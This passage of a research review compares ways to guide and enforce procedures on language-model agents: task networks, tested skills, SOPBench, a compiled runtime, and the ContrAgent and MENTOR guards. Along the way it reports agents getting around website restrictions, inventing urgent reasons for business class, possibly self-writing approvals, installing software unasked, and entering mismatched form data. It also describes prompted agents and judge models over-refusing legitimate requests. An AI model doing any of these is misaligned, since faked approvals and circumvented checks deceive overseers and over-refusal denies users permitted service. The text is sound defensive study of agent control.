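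The network stopped the loops because it starts with note-taking and the verifier checks the notes. Hsiao and colleagues say that adding "and have notes on the request and problem specification" to the unaided agent's goal would also reduce the problem in block stacking, but they give no success rate for that version. An agent that keeps its conversation history would probably not get stuck this way, so the 0% scores make the network look better than it would in a comparison with such an agent.

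But note-taking can't be the whole explanation, because Nemotron takes notes without being prompted, and the task network still raised its success on the first flight from 2% to 53%.

The networks also contain knowledge about the problems. In block stacking, the third subtask is to unstack all the blocks. The agent then only has to build the tower from the bottom up, so the network's author has solved the hard part. The game is a better test of whether dividing a task into steps helps, because the problem description advised both agents to group their units and choose an overall strategy. The network turned this advice into subtasks (form three groups, then move each group), and the agent using it did better. But an unaided agent that was stuck reading files might never have used the advice.

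### Stronger models and harder tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on 2026 models. Related experiments suggest that a written procedure helps less on a given task as models improve, but still helps on tasks that remain hard for them.

Block stacking is probably no longer a hard enough test of planning. In tests of planning from formal descriptions, Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that GPT-3.5 solved no problems while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360. The best classical planner solved 234. Travel planning is still difficult, mainly because plans often fail to meet all of the traveller's needs. In *TREK* (2026), a test of travel planning, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. Its plans were physically possible in 86.3% of cases but met all of the traveller's needs in only 50.7%. A task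 network that puts flights before hotels wouldn't do much to help a model meet those needs.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports a controlled test of giving an agent its next step. A simulated user handed the agent a project, asked for the steps out of order and changed the plan halfway through. In one version, a program added a line to each request stating whether the step was ready, blocked, cancelled or already done. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, completed the project without error.

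| Project | Reasoning before each reply | Without the added line | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | No | 38% | 84% |
| 10 steps | Yes | 80% | 88% |
| 15 steps, more dependencies | No | 50% | 87% |
| 15 steps, more dependencies | Yes | 63% | 95% |

Reasoning removed most of the benefit on the shorter project but very little of it on the longer one.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison across models. It tested written procedures called skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it thinks they are relevant. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The weakest model gained least, and GPT-5.5, which had the highest score without skills (51.5%), gained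 15.8 points. The correlation between a combination's score without skills and its gain, calculated from these results, is close to zero.

The average gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. Even so, the differences between subjects suggest that much of the benefit comes from specialist knowledge in the procedures. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics and 11.6 in software engineering, two subjects that models know well from training.

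However, a model that knows a procedure may not follow it at the right moment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The specialised agent scored higher even with GPT-5.6-sol, although its extra instructions contained no new facts about the games. When Rodionov had a short script decide when to restart after a lost game, instead of leaving that decision to the model, the general agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap, even though it had already received the rule that the script followed. Rodionov's changes also used more computation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better control.

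Decomposition alone can make a modest difference. *LAGO* (2026), a system in which one language model assigns parts of a job to specialised agents, completed four fewer tasks in a 50-task test when decomposition was turned off. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which summarises 72 runs in which capable models wrote procedures for other models, warns that stronger models have less to gain from these procedures and a greater risk of being disrupted in what they already do correctly.

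### Networks written by people and by models

Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write networks for block stacking and the unit game. They gave the model the problem description, an explanation of how the agent works and two example methods. Its networks raised success rates above those of the unaided agent, but results were mixed when compared with the human-written networks. The researchers found that model-written networks were generally less specific than human-written ones.

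For example, the person's network for the game has the agent form three groups and then move each one, while Gemini's has a subtask called "plan strategy", which leaves the strategy to the agent. Gemini's network is also poorly suited to the agent's memory. It has the agent read the request, then read the problem description, then write notes on both, but by the third subtask the request is no longer in the prompt. The intended effect of the first subtask is that the agent has read the request, but the verifier cannot confirm this from the request file because reading the file doesn't change it.

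The hand-written recipe network also contains mistakes. Three of its six methods are for tasks that no other method uses as a subtask, so the agent never reaches them. One of these tasks is "solve user request". A simple program that follows the subtasks down from the top would find all three.

More recent models have had the same trouble writing procedures without testing them. Li and colleagues had three strong agents write their own skills before starting work, and all three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some spent effort they needed for the task on writing skills, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong.

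The result changes when skills are tested. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a skill, watch an agent use it, diagnose the failures and revise the skill, with up to four candidates for each skill. They used GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks.

| Procedure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent, untested | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
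| Written by the model, then tested and revised | 60.7% |

This approach requires an automatic test of success, and the revisions improve only what the test measures. The revised skill may leave out an author's rule that no test covers, such as never booking through a particular agency. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review what the skills do before using them. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes a similar process that repaired experts' procedures that had at first made the agent worse. A designer who uses procedures only for performance would welcome such repairs, but one who wrote a step as a restriction would want to know before a program removed it.

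### Order without limits

ProcLLM's networks set the order of the work but hardly limit how the agent does it. Each task has one method with no preconditions, so the planner never has to choose between methods or backtrack, and the network is in effect a nested checklist.

The checklist items are English descriptions, not operators. During any subtask, the agent may use all four actions on any file it has permission to use, so it could write a hotel into the answer file while it is supposed to be choosing a flight. The network also leaves out many of the important decisions. For example, choosing a departing flight has only one subtask, understanding the search tool. Once that is done, the agent searches, compares and picks a flight however it chooses.

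The agent may also write any Python code. Once, when its program needed a library that the computer didn't have, the agent unexpectedly wrote code to install it instead of using another library. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Hsiao and colleagues write that neither prompts nor a task network is "a sufficient guard against unintended agent behavior", and that anyone repeating the work should isolate the agent from other systems. The software around the model enforced one limit, a list of files that the agent could read or change.

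The check at the end of each subtask can also miss invented details. For the departing flight, the verifier is given the notes, the request and the problem description, but not the flight database, so it could accept a plausible flight number and price that the agent made up. In the experiments, a separate program caught such errors by comparing the final answers with the database, but a company using the same design might not have such a program.

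In the purchasing example, the author might add a subtask called "get the manager's approval", with the effect that the notes contain the approval. Because the agent writes the notes, it could write "approved by the manager" without contacting anyone, and the verifier would accept it. An ordinary HTN planner with an approval step before every large order could not return a plan that skips that step. To give ProcLLM a comparable safeguard, the author would have to make the ordering tool refuse any large order without an approval in a record that the agent cannot edit.

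## Bank procedures for language-model agents: advice or enforcement

ProcLLM's task networks determine what a language-model agent works on next, but they hardly limit what it can do. A bank whose agent handles customers' accounts needs tighter limits, because its procedures also specify when to refuse. A designer can enforce a written procedure in two ways. With soft enforcement, the agent sees the procedure and a program records any departures. With hard enforcement, a program checks each action before it happens and blocks any that break the procedure. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had mostly got around the restrictions they met on real websites instead of stopping, which is a good reason to ask whether stating a rule is enough to make an agent follow it.

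### What SOPBench tests

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), named after "standard operating procedure", has seven simulated customer-service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a motor vehicle office. The domains have 167 tools and more than 900 test cases in total.

Each task contains a customer's request, a database and the procedure in English. The request corresponds to one main action, such as transferring money, and the procedure lists conditions that the agent must check before taking it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, an earlier version of the benchmark, describe four ways of combining conditions:

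- **Single:** to renew a vehicle's registration, check that it has valid insurance.
- **And:** to schedule a driving test, check that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test.
- **Or:** to identify a customer, check either a password or a social security number.
- **Chain:** to renew insurance, check first that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle has insurance now.

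A program varies which conditions hold. In one version of the driving-test task, all the conditions hold, so the agent should book the test. In another, the time slot is invalid, so the agent should refuse. A language model writes a customer message and a database to fit each version, and a program then runs the case to confirm the expected outcome.

To score a run, the benchmark compares the agent's actions with the same procedure written as code. The agent passes only if it meets all three of these requirements:

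1. It took no action whose conditions were unmet.
2. The final database matches the one that the coded procedure produces.
3. It made the required checks before acting.

An agent cannot meet the last requirement by guessing correctly. For example, it fails if it books a driving test without checking the customer's age, even if the customer turns out to be 20.

In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and six other models passed 31% to 49%. When a second model played a healthcare customer who kept pushing for forbidden actions, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51% to 26%. Current models are much stronger, but the benchmark is still useful for comparing ways of presenting or enforcing the same rules.

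### A procedure compiled into a program

SOPBench stores its rules in machine-readable form and generates the English procedures from them. The English loses some of the structure, such as which tool determines whether a condition holds and whether the agent may stop at the first alternative that works. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) translates the stored rules, rather than the English, into pseudo-code programs.

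Each customer goal has its own main function. The function for a credit card application works like this:

1. Collect the username, total assets and monthly income. Ask for anything missing and never make it up.
2. Call the rule "username exists".
3. If the rule does not hold, refuse and cite the evidence.
4. If it holds, apply for the card.
5. If the application fails, explain why. Do not try again with altered details.
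6. Report the result.

The rule is a separate function that specifies the condition and the tools that can check it. It returns a verdict with an excerpt from a tool's output. If a check requires the customer to log in, the compiler puts the login before the check.

The main function resembles an HTN method with its subtasks in a fixed order, and the rules resemble subtasks that have their own methods. But an HTN planner evaluates conditions itself, while here the language model reads the tool's output and decides whether the rule holds.

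A second program, the runtime, then shows the agent only the function it is working on. When the agent calls the rule, the rule's text replaces the main function in the prompt. After the agent returns a verdict, the main function comes back at the next step with the verdict filled in. The agent sees an average of about 570 characters of instructions at a time instead of about 10,000. The runtime tracks the agent's position and logs every call and return, while the agent talks to the customer, uses the tools and judges the evidence.

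Yu and colleagues compared three versions on 125 Bank tasks, of which 39 required the agent to act and 86 required it to refuse. The table shows the percentage each version passed.

| Model | Procedure text | Compiled text | Compiled text with runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
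| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

The Bank domain has 134 tasks, but the researchers left out nine that seemed impossible during setup. Counting all nine as failures lowers DeepSeek's three scores to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%.

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from refusing correctly. Its score on the refusal tasks rose from 68.6% to 93.0% with the compiled text and to 100% with the runtime, while its score on the other tasks stayed between 72% and 77%. The same compiled content in ordinary prose scored 88.0%, so the code format was not essential. Adding only the list of checking tools to the original text gave 76.8%, which was not a significant improvement. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model benefited from having each condition, its check and the required evidence together in one sequence.

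The runtime itself contributed little on Bank, where it turned nine of DeepSeek's failures into passes and one pass into a failure. The evidence that it helps is stronger across all seven domains, where it gained 58 tasks and lost 19 for DeepSeek, and gained 75 and lost 31 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Why the runtime harmed weaker models

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the runtime than with the compiled text alone. Yu and colleagues found that these models did not keep track of their position in the program unprompted, although both could work it out almost perfectly when asked directly.

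GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept checking conditions after it had done what the customer wanted. In 19 of its 64 failures with the runtime, the outcome was right and only the sequence of calls was wrong. Counting these as passes would raise its score to 64.0%, still 11 points below its score with the compiled text alone.

Qwen2.5-7B had a different problem, with its pass rate on tasks that required action falling from 46% to 10%. When the researchers showed it the active function first with the full program underneath, it scored 55.2%, about the same as with the rest hidden, so hiding the other instructions was probably not the main cause. Measurements inside the network showed that the model gave the active function only about 15% of the attention its length would predict.

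Both models date from 2024, so the harm may matter little for today's best models, but companies often choose small models to save money. The runtime also raises costs because the agent makes more calls. DeepSeek averaged about 169,000 prompt tokens per task with the runtime and 86,000 with the compiled text alone. Yu and colleagues recommend compiling the procedure first and adding the runtime only after testing whether the model keeps track of its own progress.

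### Why the runtime doesn't block anything

The runtime leaves every action available. Yu and colleagues chose this because customers change their minds partway through a conversation, and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. A program that enforced one order would sometimes block a correct action, and they consider a wrongly blocked action unrecoverable.

In return, the log makes departures from the procedure easy to find. A program can detect a verdict without matching evidence, a tool call that doesn't belong to the current step, or a main action taken before its checks were complete. But it detects them only after they have happened, so if the agent sends money to the wrong account, the log can help an auditor but can't stop the transfer.

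DeepSeek refused correctly in all 86 cases, but this concern remains because its true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, and a bank handles far more than 86 requests. Yu and colleagues themselves write that irreversible actions still need hard guards in the tools.

### ContrAgent: blocking calls that break a contract

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system of such guards called ContrAgent. Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

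The contracts use temporal logic, the kind of notation that TLPlan and TALPlanner used for their control rules. When the agent proposes a tool call, ContrAgent does the following:

1. It works out simple facts about the call, such as which tool it uses, the amount, and how many similar calls came before.
2. It updates every contract with these facts.
3. It blocks the call if some contract can no longer be satisfied. Otherwise the call goes ahead.

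Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks it before any money moves. The agent receives a message with the reason and, where possible, a permitted alternative. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same verdict.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 40 tasks from each SOPBench domain, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success is the percentage of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the percentage of forbidden requests that it did not carry out.

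| Version | Success | Safety | Success with 10 or more rules | Safety with 10 or more rules | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91 | 32 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 | 18 | 84 | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 | 6 | 96 | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 s |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt was safe mainly because it refused too many requests, and this problem grew with the number of rules. The judging model blocked most legitimate requests as well as the forbidden ones. ContrAgent avoided most of this trade-off between safety and completing permitted requests, but not on simple tasks. For procedures with one or two rules, both the prompted agent and ContrAgent's agent were fully safe, but the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted requests and ContrAgent's agent 78%. Formal rules may therefore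 add little when the procedure is very short.

The advantage of blocking was clearer with a weaker agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety of the prompted version fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a weak agent can still fail to complete a task when a guard blocks its wrong actions.

Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on, so they have a stake in these results. Their replay of recorded SOPBench runs was less favourable than the live test. The contracts caught about 75% of the 5,435 runs in which an agent had broken the procedure, and 55% of the 95 such runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rest broke rules that the contracts did not cover. One likely reason for the gap is that SOPBench's agents normally have the procedure in their prompts, so the remaining violations are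 less obvious. The agent in ContrAgent's live test had no procedure. For 19 of 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the correct runs.

Designers can also use contracts only to check records of an agent's runs, which is a form of soft enforcement. Xiao and colleagues did this with customer-service runs from another benchmark, τ²-bench, which scores agents by the final state of the database. In 46% of the o4-mini telecom runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the model changed something before looking up the customer's data usage.

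### MENTOR: blocking with directions

An agent that learns only that a call is forbidden may repeat it or give up. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore built a guard that also works out what the agent should do next. Their main example is an assistant that books business trips under a short manual:

- The agent must check the distance before any booking.
- It must not book flights shorter than 500 km.
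- It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

For a trip from x to y, MENTOR represents the first two rules as formulas, along with the duty to complete the booking:

¬(train(x, y) ∨ flight(x, y)) W checked(x, y)

G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

F(train booked(x, y) ∨ flight booked(x, y))

W means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, so the agent can book neither a train nor a flight before the check. G means "from now on", so once the tool reports a distance under 500 km, the agent can't book a flight on that route. F means "at some point before the end". Without this last formula, an agent could check the distance and stop without breaking a rule. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so a distance check for one route doesn't allow a booking on another.

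Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

| Step | The agent's call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allows it, and the result is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocks it and suggests economy |
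| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allows it, which completes the duty |

If the result at step 3 had been 350 km, MENTOR would have blocked all flights on the route, and the agent could have met its duty only by booking a train.

Agents without the guard often invented an urgent reason to get business class. This doesn't work with MENTOR because a separate language model reads the user's request at the start and records whether it contains an urgent reason. The agent can't change this record later. The approval in ProcLLM's notes was weaker because the agent could write it there itself.

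To find good suggestions, MENTOR models the rules before any task begins as a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment determines the results. For each position in the game, a program works out which calls would make it impossible to finish without breaking a rule and which would bring the agent closer to completing its duties. MENTOR can therefore block a call that would lead to a violation later, even if the call itself breaks no rule.

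Suppose an agent must archive a report before it finishes, but may not archive anything after closing the case. If the agent tries to close the case first, ContrAgent would allow this because it checks each contract separately, and each can still be satisfied on its own. The agent could then no longer archive the report as required. MENTOR would block the agent from closing the case until it had archived the report.

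MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text in the tool's response, or it can change the probabilities with which the model picks its next token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. The second approach sets the probability of forbidden tool names to zero and raises the probability of useful ones, so it requires access to the model's probabilities. Anand and colleagues tested both approaches on the Bank and Healthcare domains of the earlier version of SOPBench, with four models that anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all five attempts.

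| Agent | Bank: no guard | Bank: text | Bank: probabilities | Healthcare: no guard | Healthcare: text | Healthcare: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

The smallest models gained most from MENTOR, in contrast to the results with Yu and colleagues' runtime. The difference may come from how each system tracks the agent's progress. With the runtime, the agent has to call and return from functions correctly to get its next instructions, while MENTOR works out the agent's place in the procedure from its ordinary tool calls.

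Small models sometimes ignored the text advice in a second benchmark, MANTRA. In one task, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without first checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the check, but the agent repeated the call and never treated the patient. With control over the probabilities, the agent checked the inventory and then gave the patient cheese. On MANTRA's four domains, controlling the probabilities raised Llama's results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Stronger commercial models also gained from the text advice, though less. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 64% to 72% on one domain and from 23% to 26% on another.

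MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it can't control what an agent tells a customer, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for tasks that require conversation. It also enforces duties less strictly than prohibitions. In the MANTRA tests, it stopped an agent from finishing early only for the first 25 calls, after which the agent could leave its work incomplete.

### Comparison with HTN methods

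Yu and colleagues' programs list the steps of a procedure, as HTN methods do. ContrAgent and MENTOR use rules that exclude actions, so they allow anything that no rule mentions.

| System | Who chooses the next step | An action nobody mentioned | A departure from the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTN planner | The planner, from the written methods | Cannot appear in the plan | Cannot appear in the plan |
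| Compile, Then Page | The agent, following a listed procedure | Possible | Possible, and visible in the log |
| ContrAgent | The agent | Possible | Blocked if a contract covers it |
| MENTOR | The agent, with suggestions | Possible | Blocked if a rule covers it |

Suppose the travel assistant also has a tool for cancelling bookings, and the flight to Chicago is full. None of the rules mentions cancellation, so MENTOR would let the agent cancel a colleague's seat to make room. An HTN planner could do this only if a method listed it. Yu and colleagues' program wouldn't list the cancellation, but the agent could still make it, and the log would show a call outside the current step.

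Formal rules, like methods, can be too narrow. A contract that requires approval for any single order above 500 would still allow the three orders of 400 in the purchasing example without approval.

Rules about the order of actions do have an advantage when the agent learns important facts along the way. An HTN planner that finishes its plan in advance needs to know the distance before it can choose between the train and the flight. Otherwise a person has to prepare a plan for each possible result, as the HICAP user did for the drone flight, or the planner has to stop and plan again. MENTOR's formulas cover both results from the start, and the agent can do unrelated work in any order.

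### Who writes the formal version, and what mistakes cost

All three systems depend on someone turning a procedure into a form that a program can use. Yu and colleagues' compiler does this without a language model and translated 830 tasks in about a tenth of a second. It needed hand-written templates for only two situations, customer logins and administrator passwords. But the compiler starts from rules that SOPBench's designers had already written in a computer-readable form, and those rules also determine the scores. ContrAgent's SOPBench contracts come from the same structured procedures. The results therefore show how well the systems work when the formal version is nearly right from the start. Most organisations have their procedures only in prose. When Yu and colleagues used their runtime for a company's price quotations, people had to write the program's 13 functions and 87 steps by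 hand.

Xiao and colleagues had a language model draft ContrAgent's contracts. Their process translates each formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the original, and people inspected the contracts before use. These checks should help catch wrong formulas, but a reviewer who reads one formula at a time can easily overlook a rule that has no formula. A quarter of the recorded violations got through because rules were missing.

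MENTOR uses language models for the translation. One model writes the formulas, another writes example runs and labels them as correct or incorrect according to the manual, and a program compares the formulas with the labeled runs. A third model settles disagreements. Agreement is some evidence that the formulas are right, but both models could misread the manual in the same way, and Anand and colleagues say the process doesn't guarantee correctness.

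The choice of model to write the rules made a large difference. On one MANTRA domain, Qwen3 completed 64% of tasks in all three attempts with rules written by Claude Opus 5, and 68% with rules from GPT-5.5. With rules from a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8, it completed 34%. The agent and the guard were the same in each case, so the difference came from the quality of the translation.

A guard needs correct facts as well as correct formulas. In a patient-treatment domain, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 read the free text for MENTOR, but 2% when Llama 3.1 did. Without a guard, Qwen3 completed 33% of tasks in all five attempts, so a guard with unreliable facts was much worse than none.

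Mistakes of this kind do more harm under hard enforcement. Anand and colleagues tested a rival system, DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard wrongly decided that the agent needed the user's confirmation before doing anything, including looking up flights. It blocked 50 calls in a row, and the agent booked nothing. Under soft enforcement, a capable agent could have ignored the mistaken rule, leaving a false alarm in the log. The reverse is true when a rule is missing. A guard lets the action through without comment, while a log of every call gives a person the chance to notice it.

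Errors in the formal version can also make an agent look better than it is. Anand and colleagues found one in SOP-Bench, a different benchmark with a similar name. One of its tasks requires the agent to look up a patient's insurance status and other details and enter them in a registration form. The simulated form always returned the right answer, whatever the agent entered, and the scoring program didn't check the entries. In 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful on this task, the agent had entered details that didn't match what it had looked up. MENTOR's rules compared the entries with the looked-up details, and no successful run with its text advice had this fault.
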